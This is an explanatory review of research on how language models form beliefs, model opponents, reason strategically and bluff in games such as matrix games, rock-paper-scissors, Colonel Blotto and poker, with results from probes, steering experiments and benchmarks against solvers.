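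The models' moves followed a different pattern. When the prompt included the payoffs in all three conditions, the type was hardest to decode in the hardest condition, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time there, more often than in the simplest condition. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have gone directly from the past moves to an action without identifying the type. The hardest condition may also have been easier to play. In its sample prompt, both payoff tables have only a mixed equilibrium, and against an opponent who plays that equilibrium, both actions earn the same on average. If such ties counted as correct, a high score would require little skill.

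Beliefs also became less reliable as a game went on. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between a model's updates and those that Bayes' rule prescribes. For decoded beliefs, it fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's early updates in the matrix games were about the right size, but the later ones were too small. After fourteen rounds, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to decode from Llama's activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. An opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and cheating in between.

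### From beliefs to moves

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded beliefs influenced the models' choices by steering the models' activity towards a different belief. They compared the resulting moves with those the model made when that belief was true. In the matrix games, steering brought the moves closer to those in about 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if steering had no effect. The figure was close to 50% for gpt-oss in poker, and also in The Chameleon, where the steering relied on the cruder method of comparing words.

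The researchers then calculated what each model would have earned in the matrix games by always playing a best response to its decoded belief. This would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure exaggerates the problem, because they scored the model's own play by the probabilities it gave to the two actions. A model that gives the better action a 90% probability earns slightly less than one that always chooses it, and so counts as falling short.

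Llama closed 34.4% of the gap in earnings between random and optimal play. If random play earned 5 points a round and optimal play earned 6, Llama would earn 5.34. Best responses to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The models still fell short when the researchers counted only each model's most probable action.

Some of this loss came from a bias toward the label A. When the best response to the decoded belief was labeled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was labeled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. The bias toward A remained even when the prompt listed B first.

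Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' moves far more than steering did, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. If the models had only lacked access to a belief they already held, stating it in the prompt should have raised payoffs more reliably, so they apparently also had trouble working out which action a belief supports.

### Scoring every decision

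Kingston and colleagues compared what three small models stated with what they did at each of more than a million decisions, but did not examine the models' internal activity. The models played five games: three-card poker; Leduc poker, which adds a public card and a second round of betting; Goofspiel, in which players bid at the same time; Liar's Dice; and Dark Hex, a board game with hidden pieces. The table shows averages for play at temperature zero with no record of earlier hands. The first three columns of figures give distances from the equilibrium posterior, so lower is better.

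| Model | Stated belief | Belief that never updates | Equal probabilities | Probability on a best response to the stated belief | Same, for random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.353 | 0.528 | 0.376 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.283 | 0.180 | 0.349 | 0.390 | 0.361 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.342 | 0.431 | 0.375 |

The models' stated beliefs were closer to the equilibrium posterior than a belief that gives every possibility the same probability, but further from it than a baseline that never updates. This baseline repeats the equilibrium posterior from a player's first decision for the rest of the hand, so its distance is zero at every first decision. On later decisions alone, when players had new information, the models' distances rose to between 0.420 and 0.428, and the baseline's to between 0.417 and 0.491. The models were then about as far off as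 if they had ignored everything since their first decision. The equilibrium posterior is exact for only one of the four opponents, because the other three did not play the equilibrium strategy.

The models' moves agreed with their stated beliefs only a little more often than random moves would have. Chance agreement is high in some games because there are few possible actions, and in three-card poker it is 50%. Qwen did best in Liar's Dice, where 44% of its moves were best responses to its stated belief, against 14% by chance. OLMo had no overall advantage over chance when the researchers scored the moves it actually made.

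Some of the mismatches made little difference to the expected outcome. Assuming equilibrium play afterwards, 80% of the models' moves in three-card poker and 87% in Leduc were worth within 0.01 chips of the best available move. In Goofspiel, only 51% came that close.

A model that always makes the same move will sometimes match its stated belief by coincidence, so the researchers checked whether the models' moves changed with the position. They looked at each combination of model, game and opponent, except those in which the equilibrium strategy's most likely move never varied. In 10 of the remaining 38 combinations, the model made the same move whenever it had the same options. Mistral, for example, did this throughout Leduc poker, whatever card it held. Among combinations in which the model responded to the position in most of its decisions, Qwen's agreement with its stated beliefs was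 0.19 above chance, Mistral's was 0.17 above and OLMo's was 0.04 below.

Much of this constancy depended on the temperature setting. At temperature zero, play was constant in 16 of the 46 combinations where the researchers could test for it, though in some of these the equilibrium strategy was constant too. At 0.2, play was constant in only 5 of 50. The results on stated beliefs barely changed between the two settings. A model can therefore seem to ignore its card partly because it always gives its most probable reply. Giving the models a record of past hands also made their play less constant in most cases, but the researchers did not test whether a longer prompt without useful information would have the same effect.

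### Does a model know what it fails to use?

These studies may show that models know what to do but fail to do it, which *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls a knowing-doing gap. In its experiment, a model chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, after calculating a score for each option to work out which to choose. Its written calculation identified the right option 89% of the time, but the model did not reliably choose it. A calculation the model has just written down is stronger evidence of what it knows than a probe or an answer to a separate question.

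The mismatches that Kingston and colleagues found may instead come from their prompts, since only the question about beliefs described the opponent. For example, a model holding the Queen might say that an opponent who cannot be exploited would have the Jack with probability 0.2 after betting, but then call because it assumes its actual opponent bluffs often. Both answers may be sensible, but they count as a mismatch. The researchers plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

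Sobotka and colleagues asked about beliefs and moves in the same context, so this objection does not apply to them. The beliefs they decoded are open to a different objection, because a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates three tests: whether a probe works on new data of the kind it was fitted to, whether it still works when researchers alter the situation, and whether changing the activity it picks up changes what the model does. A probe that passes the first test may still fail the third.

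In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) showed that the parts of a model's activity that a probe relies on can differ from the parts that affect the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a probe to estimate from its activity whether each statement was true. They then broke the activity down into thousands of simpler components. Only about 12% of the components that mattered most to the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing components that mattered to both changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects, where some activity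 influenced the answer even though probes could barely extract the count from it.

A model can use information even when steering with that information has little effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a model answering medical questions. Steering failed to correct the model's errors, and the probe's confidence in a given case did not predict whether steering would help. But erasing the same information lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model did depend on it. Because 88% of the signal overlapped with other computations the task required, adding to it disturbed those computations too.

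Sobotka and colleagues reply that their definition of a decoded belief does not require the model to use it. If the model bases its move on another representation and ignores an accurate, readily available estimate, that is one way it can fail to convert beliefs into actions. They add that a model's later layers start by taking weighted sums of the activity, just as a probe does, so those layers can access whatever the probe finds. The estimates also remained decodable in the layers where the model computed its move. The payoff comparison does not depend on steering, since it shows that the available information would have supported better play whatever the model did with it.

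That last point is sound, but it doesn't establish a gap between knowing and doing. The payoff comparison used beliefs about the opponent's mix of actions, which a weighted sum of the raw history estimated almost as well as the probe did. By this standard, the printed history also contains nearly everything needed for better play. The comparison therefore shows that the models made poor use of the evidence in front of them, but not that they had already drawn the right conclusion and then ignored it.

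The researchers' best evidence for such a gap comes from the beliefs that models stated when asked, because the models produced these estimates themselves and the open models would also have earned more by best responding to them than they did with their own play. The question may have prompted a model to count past moves when it otherwise would not have. However, the researchers could decode the answer a model would later give from its activity while it was choosing a move, which suggests that answering the question and choosing a move involve similar processing.

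### Models that reason before they move

For the strongest models, researchers outside the companies can usually compare only stated beliefs with moves, because the companies do not give access to internal activity. Sobotka and colleagues repeated these comparisons with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test. They did better when identifying an opponent took two steps instead of one, and they mostly lacked the preference for a particular letter. Their belief updates still became less coherent over the rounds, though more slowly than those of the other models.

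GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, still did worse as the number of steps grew, and it favoured the letter B. But in the simplest games its moves fitted its stated beliefs well. Playing the best response to its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, compared with 28.1% of games with three. The researchers made this comparison for GPT-5.4 mini but not for the two reasoning models.

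*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* similarly reports that mismatches like the rejected bet are much less common in the most capable models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models used an external tool when a task required one. It took the share of tasks in which a model correctly judged that it needed the tool but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share in which it misjudged the need but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the version of Qwen3-235B that does not reason first and 1.96 for the version that does.

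How reasoning helps is less clear. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a locked door and a key. There was no opponent, and the model could see the whole maze. For each move, the researchers estimated how much value the model lost compared with the best move given its decoded belief. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded beliefs became vaguer. A probe located the model's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards. The loss estimates are rough, because the researchers had to infer what the model valued from its moves. Their estimate of its values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

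The reasoning text strongly influenced the move. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice in every case where it had given its original move a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than 10% of cases. Steering the model's internal activity produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a change in a random direction. Okcu and colleagues note that this does not rule out that the model uses the information in that activity. The inserted sentence also recommended a move directly, so it tested the model's response to advice more than its use of beliefs.

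The written reasoning is an imperfect record of how the model decides. The researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and required an immediate answer. They found that its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. When the model later stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled already, typically more than 500 words or word fragments earlier. The model also often changed its preferred move without changing its account of the maze. Of 682 changes in preferred move that the researchers examined, only 14 came with a change in whether the model's answers about the current position were correct. If card games are similar, a model that switches from folding to calling as it reasons may not have changed its estimate of the opponent's card.

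## Predicting what other players will do

In three-card poker, bluffing with the Jack is worthwhile only if an opponent holding the Queen calls less than a third of the time. A player deciding whether to bluff therefore needs to predict how often their opponent would call with the Queen.

Opponent modelling means estimating what a player will do from what that player has done. If an opponent has called with the Queen in only two hands out of twenty, bluffing looks profitable. Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to someone, which allows predictions that past moves alone don't support. For example, an opponent who has just seen you bet and then turn over a Jack may believe that you bluff often and start to call. Computing an equilibrium requires only the rules of the game, not information about the opponent. In equilibrium the opponent calls with the Queen one third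 of the time, but an actual opponent may call more or less often.

Researchers don't always separate tracking an opponent's moves from reasoning about its beliefs. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, treat opponent modelling as a form of theory of mind, although a player can model an opponent by counting its moves, without considering what the opponent believes.

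### Guessing two thirds of the average

Economists measure depth of reasoning with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Game theorists call a player who guesses at random level 0. A level 1 player expects the others to guess at random, which would give an average of 50, and so guesses 33. A level 2 player expects the others to guess 33 and guesses 22, and a level 3 player expects 22 and guesses 15. The guesses shrink towards 0 as the levels rise. *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) gives 0 as the game's only equilibrium. If everyone guessed the same higher number, any one of them could win by guessing lower.

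*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) reports that people usually stop at level 1 or 2, while game theory experts guess closer to 0. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts the typical first-round guess at about 37.

The equilibrium answer of 0 loses against ordinary people. Suppose nine people guess 37 on average and you guess 0. The average of all ten guesses is 33.3, so the target is two thirds of that, or 22.2. Your guess misses by 22.2, so anyone who guessed between 1 and 44 beats you. Your best guess would have been about 24, slightly above 22.2 because your own guess raises the average.

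Many recent models make this distinction. Kim described the game to 28 models in October 2025, 50 times for each of three kinds of opponent: people, other AI models, and AI models "like you". For 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against people and 0 against AIs. If a large group of people guesses 37 on average, the target is about 25, so 20 is a good guess. The other seven models were mostly older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 and Claude 3 Haiku 33, whoever the opponents were. GPT-4.1 nano typically guessed 0 against everyone, so a low guess need not reflect any thought about the opponents. A model may simply have read that 0 is the answer to this famous puzzle.

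Kim interprets the models' different guesses against people and AIs as a sign of self-awareness. Opponent modelling is a simpler explanation, since the prompt stated who the opponents were. Also telling the 21 models that the AIs were "like you" lowered their typical guesses by only about one more point on average.

People make a similar adjustment. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports a paid laboratory experiment in which the same people played against other people and against language models. Participants chose lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose 0. Those who did cited the models' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, their tendency to cooperate.

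### Estimating depth from choices

In most games, a choice doesn't reveal the player's level as clearly as a guess of 22 does. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimated levels statistically for 22 models, including o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 30 separate choices in each of 13 games, in which a table gave the payoffs for every combination of actions. The researchers then looked for the two numbers that best fit how often the model chose each action.

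One number, τ, is the average level of reasoning. The method treats a model as a population of players whose levels vary around τ, and each player believes that the others are at lower levels. In the guessing game, a level-2 player who thought that 40% of the others were guessing at random and 60% were at level 1 would expect an average of 40, and so guess about 27. The other number, γ, measures how reliably players choose what they expect to pay best. A player at level k chooses each action with a probability proportional to

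exp(γ × k × expected payoff).

A level-0 player thus chooses at random, and if γ is zero, everybody does.

The researchers rated o1 first or joint first in six games, o3-mini in seven and DeepSeek-R1 in five. The rankings varied greatly from game to game, as the estimates of τ for three of the games show:

| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
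| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.37 |

The models' written reasoning explains some of this variation. In nearly every case the researchers examined, o1 looked for the action with the best worst-case payoff. This strategy works well when one side's gain is the other's loss, but is too cautious when both players could benefit from cooperating. It also requires no prediction of what the opponent will do, so o1's τ of 4.74 can't mean it thought through nearly five levels. o3-mini more often predicted the opponent's move and responded to it. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that opponents would pursue their own payoffs, which suited cooperation better than conflict.

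Some of the estimates are weak evidence of reasoning depth. In the prisoner's dilemma, a typical mixed-motive game, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, so all players above level 0 favour it. A higher τ and a higher γ both predict more defection, so the choices alone can't separate their effects. In another game, o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus tied for the highest τ, 4.225, but their estimated γ was 0.000. At that value, players at every level choose at random, so any other τ would fit the choices about as well.

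Longer reasoning did not reliably help. In the competitive game, o1 wrote the least of the three reasoning models but did best, as did DeepSeek-R1 in the cooperation game. When Jia and colleagues told other models to reason step by step in the competitive game, τ rose from 1.13 to 4.26 for Claude 3 Opus but fell from 1.54 to 0.51 for GPT-4o, which began by wrongly assuming that the opponent wanted to minimise its payoff.

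The researchers also told models to act as people with particular characteristics, such as age, sex or religion, while leaving the payoffs unchanged. Compared with a male persona, a female one raised τ by 0.27 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude 3 Opus. Personas from sexual minorities raised τ for some models and lowered it for others. The researchers tested many combinations of model and characteristic, so some of these differences probably arose by chance.

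### Learning an opponent's pattern

When the same players meet repeatedly, each can learn from the other's past moves. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could predict an opponent's moves but did not use its predictions when choosing its own. GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, against an opponent that alternated between the two options. When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted the opponent's next move from round 5, or from round 3 when it was only watching the game, but its own moves did not follow the pattern. When it was asked to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, it began alternating from round 6.

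Some later models have coordinated better in this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of agents played it repeatedly. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o did moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. These agents had to find a pattern together, which is a different task from following a fixed one.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues compared four language models with people at rock, paper, scissors. They used an existing dataset in which 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 programs, and had the models play the same programs under closely matched conditions. Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten their own previous one. Others searched the player's moves for patterns to exploit.

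Against the programs with fixed rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. These three models found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. The open model GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on, perhaps because it handled the growing record of moves badly. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complicated fixed rule.

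To explain the differences, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs, to search for programs that could predict each player's next move. The simplest programs that predicted people and GPT OSS 120B well tracked only how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors. For the two Gemini models, the program kept a table of how often each move followed each previous move, and for GPT-5.1 it kept a larger table. An opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time, so the cycle shows up in a table of which move follows which but not in a simple count.

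None of the AlphaEvolve programs took into account that the opponent might also be predicting the player. This is consistent with both people and models finding it harder to beat opponents that looked for patterns. The AlphaEvolve programs are hypotheses about behaviour and may not describe how a person or a model decides. They also describe average people, and an expert might do better.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to models. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues cite a ten-round version in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested six models on rock, paper, scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, in experiments designed for people. The models relied on the same shortcuts as people but applied them more rigidly and adapted more slowly when circumstances changed. Results also vary with the game. *Divergent Minds,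 Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen direct comparisons, and in some of them GPT models were more generous or cooperative than people. An advantage at rock, paper, scissors therefore doesn't show that models play other games as people do.

### Habits and incentives

Counting an opponent's past moves predicts its next one only while it keeps behaving the same way. Affonso tested 25 models on games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. A player who had only counted its moves would have expected it to cooperate again, but the defection was predictable from its incentives, because nobody can retaliate after the last round.

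A player who relied on incentives to predict Claude Opus 4.6 would often have been wrong, because it still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. Over the whole game, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, so a player can't predict much about whether an opponent will cooperate just from knowing that it is a language model. Predictions based on the developer can also be wrong, because cooperation fell across successive small OpenAI models and rose across successive Google models.

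### What separated strong agents from weak ones

The largest test of agents built for such games was a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026), written by the organisers and participants, reports that 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games: Colonel Blotto, a three-player prisoner's dilemma with conversation, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, in which some players have hidden roles.

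Agents succeeded in large part by following the rules. In the final stage, 39% of Codenames games ended because an agent gave an illegal clue, and half of all Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. The top Secret Mafia agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. A high rank in that game may mostly reflect that an agent followed the rules when others did not. Colonel Blotto measured strategy more clearly, since its top three agents never ended a game with an illegal move.

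In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide the same number of troops among three battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. If you expect an opponent with 20 troops to place 10, 5 and 5, you can place 0, 10 and 10 and win two battlefields. Against an opponent who places 1, 11 and 8, the same plan loses two. One team's agents, trained on records of games, became too closely fitted to particular ways of dividing the troops. In the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up always defecting.

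Training still helped small models. Among agents limited to open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, four of the six top entries had been further trained on records of games. When there was no limit on size, five of the six top entries had no such training and relied on stronger models, often with added programs to track the game state or check moves. The exception, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters from the team In2AI, finished first across the three games other than Secret Mafia, ahead of an agent based on GPT-5.

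The quality of the training records mattered more than their number. One team got a stronger agent by discarding 80% of its records than by training on all of them. Another team added a module for memory and deduction to an untrained model, and the model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The same system won 45% of games after the team trained it on a stronger model's play. These figures come from the teams' own tests, which used different opponents.

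### Steering an opponent and training for foresight

Predicting an opponent also makes it possible to steer them. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Taboo, a conversation game in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word. The defender does not know the word and wins by identifying it before saying it by accident. OpenAI's o3 won fairly often as defender but struggled as attacker. The researchers conclude that o3 is better at interpreting what it is told than at anticipating and steering someone else. However, defending may be easier for any player, in which case a model with no particular weakness at steering would show the same pattern.

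They also used a cooperative game in which a speaker names one feature at a time and a listener has to work out which object the speaker means. Suppose the objects are a blue circle, a blue square and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A listener who takes the word literally can't choose between the two blue objects. A more strategic listener reasons that a speaker who meant the circle would have said "circle", and so chooses the blue square.

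The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B on both games, first having them imitate recorded conversations, then having each play against itself for rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes choices that earned high rewards more likely, without accounting for how the other player will adapt. Their method, Foresight Policy Optimization, adds a correction to each training step. The correction estimates how a change in one player's behaviour would alter what the other learns next, and how that would affect the first player's reward.

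The method improved play in both roles in Taboo. The researchers then tested the models on seven other games, scored from 0 to 100:

| Training | Llama-3-8B, average score | Qwen3-14B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Imitation only | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Imitation and foresight training | 60.1 | 64.3 |

Each average in the table is calculated from the seven published scores. For Qwen3-14B without training, Wang, Duan and colleagues report an average of 51.5, which doesn't match their own scores and would almost double the apparent total gain. Foresight training added 3.4 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. It did not help in every game. Llama's score in an auction fell from 29 before any training to 13 after foresight training, although it had already dropped to 12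 after imitation alone.

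## Bluffing and randomising in card games

If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents learn to fold and those cards earn little. Occasional bluffs make opponents call, so part of the profit from bluffing comes from hands where the player isn't bluffing. The bluffs also have to be unpredictable. In three-card poker, a player who bluffed with every third Jack might be bluffing at the right frequency, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would know when to call.

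### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a player could win by knowing the other's strategy and responding perfectly. Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, define it for games in which one side gains what the other loses:

exploitability = ½ × (player 1's gain from switching to a best response + player 2's gain from doing the same)

Each gain is calculated with the other player's strategy held fixed, so exploitability is zero at an equilibrium. Suppose two people both play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average they break even. But if one switched to always playing paper, that player would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4 per round. The exploitability of this pair of strategies is therefore 1/4.

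In rock-paper-scissors, playing too much rock loses nothing on average against an equilibrium opponent, who picks all three moves equally often. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, call this a frequency mistake, because an equilibrium player also plays rock, but less often. They contrast it with mistakes that lose chips even against an equilibrium opponent, such as folding a King to a bet in three-card poker. A match against an equilibrium player reveals only the second kind of mistake.

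### How a program learns to bluff

Most strong poker programs rely on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from 2007. The program plays both sides of a game for many rounds, starting with random moves. After each round, it calculates for every decision how much better or worse each action would have done, on average, than its current mix of actions. It adds this difference, called the action's regret, to a running total for that action. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

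The program also weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves would lead to that decision, assuming the player did everything possible to reach it. This assumption, the "counterfactual" in the name, lets the program keep learning about positions that its current strategy avoids.

The table follows the first player's Jack in three-card poker, where both players update their strategies after each round.

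| Round | Probability of betting | Average result of betting | Average result of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | +0.375 | +0.625 |
| 3 | 0.375 | | | | |

In round 1, bluffing does better than checking because the opponent folds half the time, even with a King, so the program bluffs with every Jack in round 2. By then the opponent has learned to call with both the Queen and the King, and every bluff loses two chips. In round 3, the program bluffs 37.5% of the time. Its strategy keeps swinging from round to round, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

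Full-size poker needs far more computation. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five public ones, which appear in stages between four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of bets, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Li, Wang and Huang (2026) report in *PokerSkill* that the two-player no-limit game has more than 10^164 positions, and that Libratus, a program that beat top professionals, needed over 15 million core-hours of computing. Such programs group similar hands to make the problem manageable. Several surpassed people between 2015 and 2020 without using language models, so the question is how well a language model plays without these methods.

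### Unaided models at the table

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* tested eight models at Leduc poker and limit hold'em. The strongest were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Their opponents were three programs trained by reinforcement learning and one based on regret minimisation. Each pairing played 50 deals, then replayed them with the seats swapped so that both sides had the same cards.

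All eight models lost to the regret-minimisation program in both games. In Leduc, losses ranged from 8 chips for GPT-4o and o4-mini to 114 for Qwen2.5-3B. The larger models did better against the other programs. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, won 41.5 and 60.5 chips from two of them and lost 22 to the third.

The small losses are weak evidence. Between 1 and 14 chips change hands in a game of Leduc. If the typical number is three, luck could easily shift the total over 100 games by about 30 chips, although swapping seats reduces this. The loss of 114 chips is too large for luck to explain.

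The models made three recurring errors when reasoning through hands in writing. They relied on rules of thumb instead of calculating. They also misjudged basic facts. GPT-4o, for example, called a King and a Ten weak and favoured folding, though that hand wins about 60% of the time. Some models also acted against their own conclusions. Qwen2.5-3B correctly concluded that it should fold a Three and a Ten, but then raised.

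Provost and colleagues tested newer models at two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands. Results are measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per 100 hands. Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Actual result | Result corrected for luck |
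|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −54.9 | −57.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 |
| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won chips from GTO Wizard AI but played worse than it did, according to AIVAT, a correction that removes luck without favouring either side. For GPT-5.4, AIVAT first replaced the hand GTO Wizard AI held with an average over all the hands it could have held, which reduced the gain from 29.05 to 5.52. It then subtracted 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for opponent choices that happened to help GPT-5.4, leaving −17.84. The method cuts random variation to about a third, so 5,000 hands give roughly the precision of 50,000 uncorrected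 ones, but the top few models are still too close to rank.

Reasoning before each move made a large difference. Without it, GPT-5.4 did little better than the program that folded every hand. Models also improved greatly in the less than three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3. GPT-4 once reported five Fives on a board that showed three. Even GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating cards of different suits as if they matched, which matters because five cards of one suit make a strong hand.

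Public contests in 2026 mostly pitted models against each other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a knockout tournament that Google DeepMind and Kaggle held in February for the eight highest-ranked models on their poker leaderboard. In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), each pair of six models played 1,000 hands, and GPT-5.2 came first, winning 143 big blinds per 100 hands. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at tables of ten. Luck alone might not explain a lead as large as GPT-5.2's, but a model can win that much from weak opponents and still lose to a near-equilibrium player. *Poker Arena* ran 50 sessions of 1,000 hands with seven models and scored nine separate skills, such as choosing the size of a bet, to give more than a single ranking.

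### Solvers and written rules

A model trained on good play can learn to sound like a professional without learning to calculate well. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about 5,000 decisions by a solver, a program that computes equilibrium strategies. Each decision came with an explanation in the style of a professional. They then rewarded the model for choosing actions with high regret totals. Its loss to the regret-minimisation program in Leduc fell from 68.5 chips to 34. On a scale from 0 to 2, its score for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, but its score for getting the facts right rose only from 0.86 to 1.06.

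They then let the same model consult a solver, which returned the recommended action and figures such as the hand's chance of winning. With the solver, the model lost only 3 chips to the regret-minimisation program in Leduc and 5 in limit hold'em, where it had previously lost 101. The researchers attribute the remaining losses to occasional failed calls to the solver, although differences this small could also be luck. The solver supplies the strategy, which the model requests, follows and explains.

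Li and Huang reverse these roles. Their language model reads the rules of a game and proposes ways to compare hands, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one. It scores each hand on these features, an ordinary program groups similar hands, and regret minimisation computes a strategy for the groups. In two hold'em endgames, this method made the strategy up to 62% less exploitable than grouping hands by expected strength did. The method also beat a simple ranking in a game invented for the study, so the model wasn't only repeating poker advice.

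*PokerSkill* gives the model written advice instead of a solver. A program classifies the position, using about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand, and selects the relevant advice. It also rules out unsuitable actions. For example, it limits how many further bets a medium-strength hand may call. The language model chooses among the actions that remain. Each agent played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, with the same correction for luck:

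| Player | Unaided | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Rules with no language model | | −13.2 |

Li and colleagues claim that the models play at expert level without training or solvers. The models received no extra training, and no solver ran during play, but much of the solvers' knowledge reached them through the written rules they were given. The experienced players who wrote those rules had studied solvers for years, and the rules include tables of how often to raise, call or fold each starting hand.

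The claim of expert-level play rests on a comparison with Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018. In an earlier match against GTO Wizard AI, Slumbot lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, more than any of the three models lost when given the rules. But unaided GPT-5.5 also lost less than Slumbot, as did a player that used only the rules and always took the first action they permitted. This standard would therefore count the rules-only player as an expert too. A match against professionals would be a better test.

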